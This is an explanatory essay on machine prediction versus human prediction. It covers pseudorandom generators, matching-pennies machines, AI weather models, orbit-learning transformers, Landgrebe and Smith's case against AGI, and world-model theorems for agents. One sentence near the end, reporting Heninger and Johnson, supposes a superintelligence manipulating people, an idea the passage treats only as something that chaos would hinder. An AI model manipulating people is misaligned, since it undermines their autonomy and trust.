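Several groups have looked for a visible difference between quantum random bits and computable sequences. Calude, Dinneen and Dumitrescu (2009), in *How Random Is Quantum Randomness?*, compared strings of 2^32 bits from quantum devices with bits of pi and output from mathematical software, and found some statistically significant differences. Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability*, presented their results as evidence that quantum bits are non-computable. But a physical device may have a slight bias or correlation between bits, which can make its output look different from pi's whether or not those bits are computable.

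Abbott and colleagues tried to get around this by using the bits for a task in which incompressible strings should have an advantage. The Solovay–Strassen test checks whether a number is prime by trying randomly chosen smaller numbers. If the number isn't prime, at least half of the choices will show this. Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved that a long enough, nearly incompressible string can supply choices that detect every composite number, whereas a more compressible string might miss some.

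The experiment used 80 strings of 2^26 bits (about 67 million) from each of six sources: a quantum device built from a superconducting circuit, pi, and four software generators. The first primality test used each string to show that all 246,683 Carmichael numbers of up to 16 digits, which resemble primes, are composite. The score was the number of choices needed per Carmichael number.

The first few primality tests showed no significant difference between the quantum bits and the others. A final one did, but Abbott and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was an algorithmic property of the strings. The clearest difference was in a simple frequency count, on which the quantum bits did worst because of the device's known bias. *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability* (Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer, 2021) increased the statistical power almost a thousandfold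 over an earlier search. It also included repeating strings to check whether the tests can detect repetition. More data makes such a search more sensitive, but the finite-record argument applies to a record of any length.

The argument that quantum bits are non-computable therefore rests on physics. A predictor doesn't need to know whether it is correct. If the bits behave like tosses of a slightly biased coin, the predictor will find the bias by counting zeros and ones.

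### Pseudorandom numbers

A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short starting value, called a seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. Its output is computable, and some generators are easy to predict once one knows where to look. A linear congruential generator, one of the simplest types, computes each number from the last by the rule

x_(t+1) = (a·x_t + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 8 and a start of 0, it produces 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1 and then repeats. In binary, the last bits of these numbers are 01010101 and the middle bits are 01100110. Only the first bit takes all eight steps to repeat. In general, if m is a power of two and a and c are chosen to make the series as long as possible, the k-th bit from the right repeats every 2^k steps.

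Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on the output of many such generators and tested them on new values of a and c. The models learned to predict the series for moduli up to 2^32. Tao and colleagues found that a small model trained with m = 2,048 used these repeating bits. After 2^k numbers, it could copy the lowest k bits from 2^k steps earlier, so its accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It had in effect found a partial rule for the low bits before it could predict the whole number.

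Permuted congruential generators hide this pattern by scrambling the number and outputting only part of it. One is the default in NumPy, a widely used Python library, and Abbott and colleagues included one from this family in their comparison with quantum bits. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) found that transformers could predict smaller versions of these generators, again with values of a and c that the models hadn't seen in training. Published attacks on these generators require a and m in advance. In a separate experiment with unscrambled numbers and m = 2^16, the models saw only the top bit of each number but still guessed the 256th bit correctly 95% of the time.

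The difficulty grows quickly with m. To reach 90% accuracy, the models had to see about ½√m earlier numbers, which is 128 for m = 2^16 and 1,024 for m = 2^22, the largest that Tao and Barkeshli tried. From m = 2^20 on, training succeeded within their budget only if they first trained the models on smaller generators. If the same formula held for NumPy's version, which has m = 2^128, a model would need 2^63 earlier numbers, about nine billion billion.

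### When computing power is the obstacle

In principle, we can predict the large generators with few errors too. Suppose we know a generator's program but not its 128-bit seed. We can run the program with every possible seed, guess the bit that most of the remaining seeds produce, and then discard the seeds that produced the wrong bit. Every error eliminates at least half of the remaining seeds, so this predictor makes at most 128 errors, however long the sequence. But the first guess requires trying about 3.4 × 10^38 seeds, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second.

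Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* cites a Google chip that took minutes to draw random samples from a complicated quantum state, a task that would take the best ordinary computers 10^25 years. The essay argues that these samples are no obstacle to AI because they have no experimentally checkable feature to predict. Some measurable quantities might be a real obstacle, if a quantum computer can calculate them but an ordinary one can't in a reasonable time, even after learning from data. An ordinary program could still calculate them eventually, so the obstacle would again be time.

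For any fixed, finite set of questions, some program contains all the answers, even if the questions are whether each of the first million programs halts. Non-computability alone is therefore never the obstacle to answering them. In practice, we lack the time to work out the answers, a proof that settles them, or, for quantum bits, any information about the outcome before the measurement. Non-computability limits methods that have to work for infinitely many cases. For example, no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it terminates, so a tool that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give none.

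## Where have machines out-predicted people without knowing the mechanism?

Human choices, hurricanes and planetary orbits are all at least partly predictable. Machine predictions of them test whether partial regularities are enough to beat people when the machine has no account of their causes. A machine's success in these cases doesn't test the theorem that every computable predictor makes infinitely many errors on a non-computable sequence, because nobody has shown that any of the three is non-computable.

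### Guessing heads or tails

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In the long run, nobody can beat a player who chooses by tossing a fair coin, but people are bad at choosing randomly themselves.

Poundstone's *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* describes a 1937 American radio series that asked listeners to receive random symbols by telepathy. Louis Goodfellow, a psychologist who worked on the programme, realised he could predict the listeners' guesses. When he asked other people to make up the results of five coin tosses, 78% started with heads. The listeners also avoided long runs. If H is the symbol most of them chose first, they sent in HHTHT almost thirty times as often as TTTTT, although a fair coin produces both equally often. Goodfellow could use these frequencies to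 predict guesses without knowing why people prefer heads.

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs each built a relay machine that played matching pennies against colleagues. In *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, Hagelbarger (1956) suggested that a machine able to adjust to a changing environment might be useful to the telephone industry, whose many customers had changing needs.

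*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how both machines worked. Hagelbarger's machine recorded whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last play, which gave eight possible situations. Each situation had a counter that went up by one when repeating would have won and down by one when changing would have won. The counter stopped at +3 and −3, so recent plays soon outweighed old ones. If the machine had won the last two times in a situation, it followed the counter. If it had won once, it followed the counter with odds of three to one, and if it had lost both times, it chose at random.

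Shannon's machine used only about half as many relays. It used the same eight situations, but from the opponent's side. In one of them, the player loses, repeats the same choice and loses again. If the player then switched choices both of the last two times this happened, the machine predicts another switch. If the player switched once and repeated once, the machine chooses at random. In the 1953 memo quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), Shannon wrote that the machine looks for certain types of patterns in its opponent's behaviour and remembers the ones it finds. Its memory held 16 bits, two for each situation. With this memory it beat all comers, according to a book review in the South China Morning Post.

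Both machines work much like the transition table, except that each row represents what has just happened in the game instead of the last bit. Neither contains a theory of why a player who has lost twice might switch, though their designers had to guess that winning and losing would matter.

Hagelbarger recorded 5,218 wins for his machine in 9,795 plays against people. That is only 53.3%, but luck alone would give a lead that large less than once in ten billion tries. Hagelbarger and Shannon also had their machines play each other for several thousand games, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues repeated the match in software. Hagelbarger's machine was ahead in three of ten games after 50 plays, but after 200 plays it had lost all ten, by an average of 87 to 113. A third program, a simple form of prediction by partial matching, beat Shannon's machine by 114 to 86 on average.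 It looks for the longest earlier stretch of play that matches the latest one. Breazu and colleagues also tried it against people and say that it usually won, but they give no scores because the results varied so much from person to person.

These machines win only if the opponent has habits. In *Mind Reader*, Satat combined 26 predictors, some based on Shannon's and Hagelbarger's machines, and gave less weight to those with larger past errors. Against a random number generator instead of a human player, the program was wrong half the time. The first side to reach 500 points won, and the game lasted 997 of a possible 999 plays.

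People can also change their habits. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) describes a game that collected bits from volunteers for a quantum physics experiment. Earlier psychological studies had found that people choose more randomly in competitive games that reward randomness, so the volunteers played against a program that predicted each bit from at most the last three. Someone who kept track of the 16 bits in Shannon's machine could play its defeating sequence and win whenever the machine made a prediction.

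### Rock-paper-scissors

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, tested a similar method on 52 students at Zhejiang University, who each played 300 rounds for money. Their program contained several Markov models with different memory lengths. Each model worked like a transition table and chose the move that would beat the player's most likely next move. Before each round, the program picked the model with the best recent score. For 41 of the students, it used memories of one to five moves and scores from the last five rounds, and for the other 11, memories of up to ten moves and scores from the last ten rounds.

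The program beat more than 95% of the players. Its average lead (wins minus losses) was about 37 in the first version and 36 in the second. Two random players would typically finish about 14 apart, so luck is unlikely to explain a lead of 37 in a single match and certainly doesn't explain an average of 37 over dozens of matches. Against one student, the program won 198 rounds, drew 55 and lost 47. Another student beat it by four, which Wang and colleagues reasonably attribute to chance.

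Little of the program's lead came from a preference for one move. The students chose rock about 107 times in 300, paper 96 and scissors 97. Always playing paper would have produced an average lead of only about ten. The rest of the program's lead must have come from the order of the moves.

The models were combined because the best memory length varied from player to player, but the combination wasn't especially good at choosing among them. Wang and colleagues calculated how each model would have scored alone on the moves of the 11 students who faced the larger version. The combined program's lead of 36 was better than the ten models' average of 29, but four of the models would have done better. The one with a memory of four would have led by 48. Ten rounds are too few to judge a model by, because over ten rounds the model with a memory of four gains about 1.6 points on average, while luck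 typically moves a score by 2.6. Weighting the models by their whole record, as in prediction with expert advice, would reduce the effect of luck.

### Choices in psychology experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a single model for predicting human choices across many tasks. Binz and colleagues made it by further training a large language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added an option.

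Centaur's accuracy doesn't show that it arrives at choices the way people do. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions of some experiments with an order to always choose a particular letter. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often went on predicting the choices that people had made under the original instructions. This suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the records themselves, such as the order of earlier answers, a shortcut that doesn't reduce its accuracy on the original experiments.

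### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasting is a harder test for machines than matching pennies, because the forecasters are professionals with decades of data and physical theory, whereas most people who play matching pennies have had no practice. Human forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center produce its official forecasts by comparing the output of many computer models. The traditional models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture. Google DeepMind's model, which has no such equations built in, learned from a reconstruction of past global weather and from records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones.

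In the 2026 season, up to September 6, DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms better than the official forecasts did. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), puts the advantage at up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead. The model predicted the strength of storms about as well as the official forecasts did. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The centre that issues the official forecasts has used AI models since June 2025, so its forecasters could take the model's output into account, but they still predicted paths less accurately than the model alone.

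The comparison covers part of one season, and the model depends partly on physics. Learned weather models generally start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that a physics-based system produces from observations. The past weather in their training data was reconstructed in the same way, so some of the physics also reaches the model through that data.

A model could also have learned something equivalent to the equations without anyone programming them in. Accuracy on ordinary forecasts can't show whether it has, but deliberately changing the starting conditions gives some evidence.

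### Small disturbances

In the real atmosphere, small disturbances grow quickly at first. An error the size of a single cloud soon affects a thunderstorm and, days later, whole weather systems. Because the smallest errors grow fastest, each tenfold improvement in measuring the starting conditions adds less forecasting time than the last. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it is the usual reason for thinking that detailed forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks.

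Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested this on Pangu-Weather, one of the first learned models to rival traditional forecasts. They ran it from slightly different starting conditions and measured how fast the forecasts diverged. When the starting differences were as large as today's measurement errors, the forecasts diverged about as fast as they do in physics-based models. The rapid early growth was missing when the differences were much smaller. Anyone using Pangu-Weather to study the atmosphere would therefore conclude that accurate enough measurements allow forecasts any length of time ahead.

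We should probably expect this from the training. The model learned to predict weather a few hours or days ahead from records that are blurred at small scales, and a disturbance too small to appear in them has almost no effect on the model's training score. So the missing growth does little harm to daily forecasts.

In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) searched for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts from DeepMind's GraphCast, an earlier learned model. These conditions reduced its average error ten days ahead by 86%, and its forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. Vonich and Hakim take this as evidence against the two-week limit. The result is hard to interpret, because if GraphCast also lacks the fast early growth of errors, its forecasts would last longer than the real atmosphere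 allows. When they put the same starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, so a good part of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's faults.

Storms stronger than any in the training data are a more practical worry. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the weather model FourCastNet with some storms removed from the data. One version, trained without any cyclones of category 3 or above, predicted ordinary global weather as well as the full version did, but it couldn't accurately forecast category 5 storms, the strongest kind. Its everyday scores would not have warned a user about this failure. Other versions were missing the strong storms from just one ocean basin, and they still had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, so FourCastNet could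 apply what it had learned about strong storms in other basins.

### Orbits without Newton's law

With the weather, nobody can write down a short formula that a model ought to have found. With planets we can. Kepler described their orbits as ellipses in 1609, and astronomers could predict positions from his laws for decades before Newton explained the ellipses by a force. Newton's force is proportional to the product of two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them:

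F = G·m₁·m₂ / r².

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation. They used the law to simulate millions of solar systems and trained the transformer to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The study didn't compare the transformer with people, but few people could predict orbits this accurately by eye.

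To find out what the model had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained it on a small part of the data for a second task, predicting the force on a planet, and examined its predictions for the rest. A model that already represented masses and distances as Newton's theory does should need only a few examples, since a short formula gives the force from them. The transformer's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues then applied symbolic regression, a search for the simplest formula that fits a set of numbers, to the predicted forces. The resulting formulas made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a predictor given the true masses and positions, so the method was capable of finding it.

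Experiments with the board game Othello hint at what such models learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained models on the moves of games and then asked them for the positions of the pieces. The answers were often wrong, but the wrong boards tended to allow the same legal next moves as the real ones. The differences between those boards don't matter for predicting the next move, but they do matter for working out who is winning.

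The orbit test measures which facts a model readily uses when it learns a new task, so the model might contain Newton's law in some form that a little extra training doesn't reveal. The test also concerns one fairly small transformer trained only on positions. Still, the transformer was trained on millions of noise-free solar systems that obeyed a single law, and it became an excellent predictor but didn't use that law on the next task. It learned to continue orbits like the ones it had already seen, whereas Newton's formula also gives the path of a cannonball and the height of the tides.

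## Must a learner understand its world fully to outperform humans?

The transformer that predicted orbits without using Newton's law had only one task. People deal with a much wider range of situations, and some critics of AI think that no machine can match them across that range. At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can compute or accurately model some parts of the world, including the human brain.
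2. A machine would have to model those parts to do as well as people.
3. So no machine can do as well as people, let alone better.

At least part of the first premise is well supported. No program can compute the halting sequence, and the rapid growth of small disturbances limits detailed weather forecasts. But the second premise doesn't follow from the first and needs its own argument.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

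Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith developed this argument in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. According to the University at Buffalo, where Smith works, their two main reasons are that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that runs on a computer. They conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as capable as people in every area, is impossible.

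Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean more than a complicated one. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that they attribute to such systems. For example, the system's parts and boundaries keep changing, an outside source of energy stops it from settling down, and small differences at the start can become large later. Simon gives the weather and the stock market as examples.

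In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) explain that they aren't claiming the brain is non-computable. They are materialists and don't deny that a computer could simulate a brain given the right equations and starting conditions. But these would have to cover about 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Landgrebe and Smith think nobody will ever obtain such a description, so faster computers wouldn't help.

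Landgrebe and Smith also doubt that a machine could learn the model from data. The usual guarantees for machine learning assume that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. They argue that human behaviour breaks this assumption because it is non-ergodic, meaning that the average over one history can differ from the average over all possible histories. They borrow an example from Ole Peters of a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, while the typical player has about half a percent of their starting wealth left.

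Defenders of AI sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, and that it applies only to a fixed function, whereas people face situations that keep changing.

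However, a learner can succeed without a guarantee of success. A source that tosses a coin once and repeats the result forever is also non-ergodic, but a learner that always predicts a repeat of the last bit makes at most one error on it. In Peters's gamble the wealth is non-ergodic, but a model with two equally likely outcomes describes it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this example is much simpler than a real complex system, which in their view lacks the recurrent patterns that a model needs. But if a system had no lasting patterns at all, people would have nothing to learn from it either. Landgrebe and Smith believe that the brain can still respond well to new situations without preparation, an ability they call intelligence, but they don't explain why only a brain could have it.

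### How good does the model have to be?

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, attacks both premises. He distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, which they compare with the unsolvability of the halting problem. But that unsolvability was proved by deriving a contradiction, and they offer no similar proof. They rely instead on the failure of existing methods and on the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

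Rapaport also denies that an intelligent machine has to copy a brain or predict the world perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, a standard that human drivers don't meet. Rapaport would count serious accidents instead. If the cars have fewer than human drivers do, they are safer, even if some of their accidents are of a kind people never have. More detail doesn't always help, either. For example, the pilot of a hot-air balloon doesn't need to know the position of every atom of gas.

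This is slightly unfair to Landgrebe and Smith, because their book calls a model adequate if its errors don't matter for the purpose at hand. Simon quotes that definition in a longer 2024 paper, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, and builds his reply around it. For the sake of argument, he grants that no computer can adequately model certain complex systems. He then asks whether people do anything that would require such a model.

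Landgrebe and Smith's case depends on the idea that people cope with complex systems. Simon thinks people don't cope if coping means doing as well as someone with an adequate model would. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people follow a rule of thumb and pack both sunscreen and an umbrella. If that counts as coping, people do cope, but a computer can follow rules of thumb too.

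Even experts may succeed without knowing what is going on. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein about a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot, and the fire was too quiet. The lieutenant noticed only that this fire didn't behave like other kitchen fires, and he ordered everyone out. Then the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he didn't know existed.

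Simon separately answers the claim that AGI would require emulating the brain. To predict where a particular hurricane will land, we need an accurate model of that hurricane, but we can simulate a realistic hurricane without one. Similarly, it may be impossible to copy a particular person perfectly, but an AGI only has to be another system with human-level intelligence. Simon adds that artificial neural networks are also very hard to copy without their exact parameters, even though they run on ordinary computers. A slightly stronger connection can change a few decisions and then everything that follows from them.

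Saba's (2022) review, which shares the book's title, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, is more sympathetic. Saba is convinced that no known mathematics can model the mind, but objects to the conclusion that AGI is impossible. Saba argues that somebody may discover new mathematics, and that engineers can build systems they can't model. For example, an ordinary computer can run a program that rewrites itself while it runs, even though no general method predicts what all such programs will do. Neural networks are also a fairly good example, since engineers write the training procedure without knowing exactly what the trained network will compute.

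Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, accept that machines can partially emulate the mind, just as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. The comparison doesn't help their case much, because a forecast, though incomplete, is far better than most people could make themselves.

### A lower error rate is enough

To outperform people, a machine needs a lower error rate than theirs, which may be well above zero. In the Omega-driven sequence, each bit repeats the one before it three times in four, and no computable predictor can have a long-run error rate below 25%. Suppose a person notices the bias and guesses "repeat" at random 75% of the time, to match the observed frequency. This person is wrong

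0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%

of the time. A transition table soon learns to guess "repeat" every time, so its error rate approaches 25%. It never stops making errors and contains no information about how Omega works, but it still does much better than the person.

The theorem that every computable predictor errs infinitely often on a non-computable sequence doesn't imply that people can predict such a sequence better than machines. If a program could in principle reproduce a person's predictions, that person also errs infinitely often on such a sequence, and the dominance bound limits the person's lead over the Solomonoff predictor to a constant.

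A learner can use human predictions that no program could reproduce. Suppose a person and a program each guess N = 10,000 bits, and a learner weights their guesses by their past errors. With these two experts, the regret bound √((N/2) ln 2) is about 59, so the learner's expected number of errors is at most 59 more than the better expert's. The bound holds however the person arrives at the guesses. But the learner needs those guesses, so this doesn't show that a machine could do as well alone.

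Landgrebe and Smith could reply that beating people at one task isn't general intelligence. As Rapaport notes, their book argues against AGI, not against systems built for a single purpose. To refute them, a machine would have to do well at many tasks, including unfamiliar ones. But the standard for each task would still be what people actually achieve.

### Could people have a non-computable ability?

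If no program could reproduce human predictions, the impossibility theorem might not apply to people. The argument against machines would then need evidence that people can predict something that machines can't.

The best-known argument for a non-computable human ability comes from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent and rich enough formal system, a true statement that the system can't prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that people can see that this statement is true, so human thought can't be such a system. In the longer paper, Simon points out that their argument requires people to recognise that the statement is true for every consistent system, which is doubtful. Even if they could, they might still use only computable methods to deal with weather, markets and other people.

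*Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) presents a related argument that doesn't use Gödel's theorem. It concludes that, in a certain set-up, at least one person can't be both computable and sound, where soundness roughly rules out asserting something false. But people often assert false things, so they could all still be computable. Turing made a similar point about machines in a passage quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009). He wrote that arguments from Gödel's theorem assume a machine that never makes errors, which intelligence doesn't require.

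*Beyond Turing Machines* argues that a system that interacts with its environment can go beyond any machine specified completely in advance. This wouldn't give people an advantage over computers, because computers can interact with their environment too. A computer that receives Omega's digits from outside can print them, although no program could produce them by itself.

We could test for a human advantage directly by asking people and machines to predict whether difficult programs halt, before anyone has settled the answers. A large and lasting lead for people would be interesting evidence, though not proof, because for any finite set of questions, some program contains the answers. Machines outperformed people in matching pennies and hurricane forecasting.

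### Mathematics

No program can decide every mathematical statement, because it could then also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. If machines had to decide every statement to outperform people, they could never do so in mathematics.

In 2026, however, AI systems proved several major conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Levent Alpöge and Claude published their proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The undecidability result didn't prevent this because it concerns methods that must answer every question, while proving one conjecture takes only one proof. Nobody has shown that people can decide every mathematical statement either.

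The Riemann proof also bears on Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about AI test scores. They argue that high scores often reflect badly made tests or answers that leaked into the training data. For instance, OpenAI audited 138 problems from a well-known programming test and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such flaws don't prove AGI impossible, but they predict that new tests will show that machines can't handle sequences absent from their training data. They wrote this in October 2026, six weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so the proof can't have leaked into the training data.

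This case disproves the simpler argument that a machine can't excel in a field unless it can answer every question there, but it isn't a complete refutation of Landgrebe and Smith. Alpöge worked with Claude, so the result wasn't a contest between a person and a machine. Mathematics also has fixed rules, whereas Landgrebe and Smith are mainly concerned with open environments where the rules and the participants keep changing.

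### What a competent agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason to think that outperforming people requires some understanding of the world. It proves that an agent that can achieve enough different many-step goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can always see which one it is in, has at least two actions to choose from, and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities stay the same over time. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't act at random and that, for every goal with at most n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure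 rate.

Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

If P is 1/2 and δ is 10%, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and 2.4 for goals of 1,001 steps. An agent with a high failure rate still needs a model, since the error for 1,001 steps is at most 3.2 points even when δ is 50%. But for a rare event with a P of 1%, the bound for 101 steps and a δ of 10% is about 1.5 points. That is more than P itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

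To extract the model, we ask the agent to choose between two ways of achieving a goal. Suppose a robot sometimes manages to open a sticky door, and we want to estimate its probability of success only from which button it presses. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 attempts, or press a green button and have the door open more than k times. A competent robot will press green when k is small and red when k is large. If it switches at k = 30, its choices imply that the door opens about 30% of the time. When the two options are almost equally likely to succeed, an imperfect robot may press either button, which limits the accuracy of the estimate.

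We can repeat this for every state, action and outcome. The theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a table of probabilities. The agent doesn't need to have an explicit table or use one for planning.

An agent whose goals all concern the next state doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always makes the best choice, it may be impossible to infer anything about the environment's transition probabilities from its choices.

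They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the estimated probabilities were still fairly accurate on average. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest number of steps at which the agent still did well on average.

### Extensions and criticisms from 2026

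Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomize their actions and to environments they can only partly see. An agent therefore can't avoid needing a model by randomizing. For randomizing agents in fully visible environments, the theorem requires a failure rate below 50% and gives a somewhat weaker error bound. In the door example, with 100 attempts, a true probability of 1/2 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is 7.9 percentage points. Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent must be good at, though their number still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

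Other work questions how much the theorem implies about real agents, which are good at some goals and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent isn't competent at all the required goals, its behaviour may fit two different models of the environment equally well. We can then recover only the parts of the model that matter for what the agent does well. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) criticises the goals in the proof as unnatural, and measures how much information about the world a less general agent contains. The goals in the door example do seem odd, because the robot's choice of button depends on which outcome is more likely, and we never check whether it can open the door.

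In practice, an agent may learn an accurate model of its world from only a few goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes an agent trained to move a simulated robot arm to just four positions. The agent's Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each action, were enough to reconstruct an accurate model of how the arm moves. A new agent trained inside that model performed almost as well as possible on three tasks. Agents that performed better also tended to contain more accurate models.

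Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and that where learning such a model isn't feasible, nothing guarantees success on long tasks. This partly supports the sceptics, but the researchers stress that it applies to natural agents as well as artificial ones. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can get an adequate model of the human environment, then people can't be competent in the theorem's sense either, which leads back to Simon's point about coping.

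### Knowing the odds without knowing the cause

The world model in this theorem is a table of probabilities and doesn't have to include the process behind each outcome. If we treat the Omega-driven sequence as a simple environment, a table with the entry "the next bit repeats with probability 3/4" has zero error. But whether a particular bit repeats depends on Omega's next two digits, which the table doesn't help predict.

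The probabilities may also leave out what causes what. Richens and colleagues consider two variables that change at the same time. In almost all cases, the same table of probabilities is compatible with either variable causing the other. An agent can achieve its goals without knowing which is true, as long as the environment stays the same. But Richens and Tom Everitt proved earlier that an agent needs a causal model if it can adapt to enough changes in its environment.

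It therefore helps to distinguish three kinds of knowledge, using a barometer as an example. Someone who knows only that storms tend to follow a falling needle has found a correlation. That is enough to forecast storms while the barometer works, but the person might also push the needle up to try to prevent one.

An adequate model gives the right probabilities for the decisions someone has to make, including the results of their own actions. Anyone with such a model knows that pushing a barometer's needle doesn't affect the weather. Full understanding would also include the air movements that determine whether a particular storm arrives.

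A learner can outperform humans without fully understanding its world, which humans don't fully understand either. Correlations can be enough to beat people at forecasting under stable conditions. According to the theorem, success at many long tasks requires an adequate model, but not full understanding.

### Where more intelligence buys little

Some things are so hard to predict that even an ideal predictor would be only slightly better than a person. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call this a low ceiling. They argue that chaos would make many things unpredictable even for a superintelligence that had unlimited computing power but still had to obey the laws of physics.

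In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows exponentially. Suppose errors double every two days, and a forecast is useful until its error reaches 1,000 times its initial size. The forecast then lasts about 20 days. Doubling the accuracy of the measurements adds two days, and making them a thousand times as accurate adds only about 20. No amount of intelligence can remove the uncertainty completely, since quantum physics limits the accuracy of any measurement.

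Heninger and Johnson allow that intelligence can still be useful in chaotic systems. A learner can often predict how frequently something will happen without predicting when, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. But in some chaotic systems the frequencies themselves change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. Researchers don't yet know how much the chaos in single neurons affects the whole brain.

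A small advantage in prediction is hardly noticeable in a single decision, but it can matter if a predictor uses it often enough. Suppose the lowest possible error rate is 45% and a person's is 48%, so the ideal predictor makes only three fewer errors per hundred predictions. Each bets on 1,000 bits at even odds, staking the best fixed share of its capital each time, which is 10% for the ideal predictor and 4% for the person. If their error rates hold exactly, the ideal predictor ends up with about 150 times its starting capital and the person with 2.2 times.

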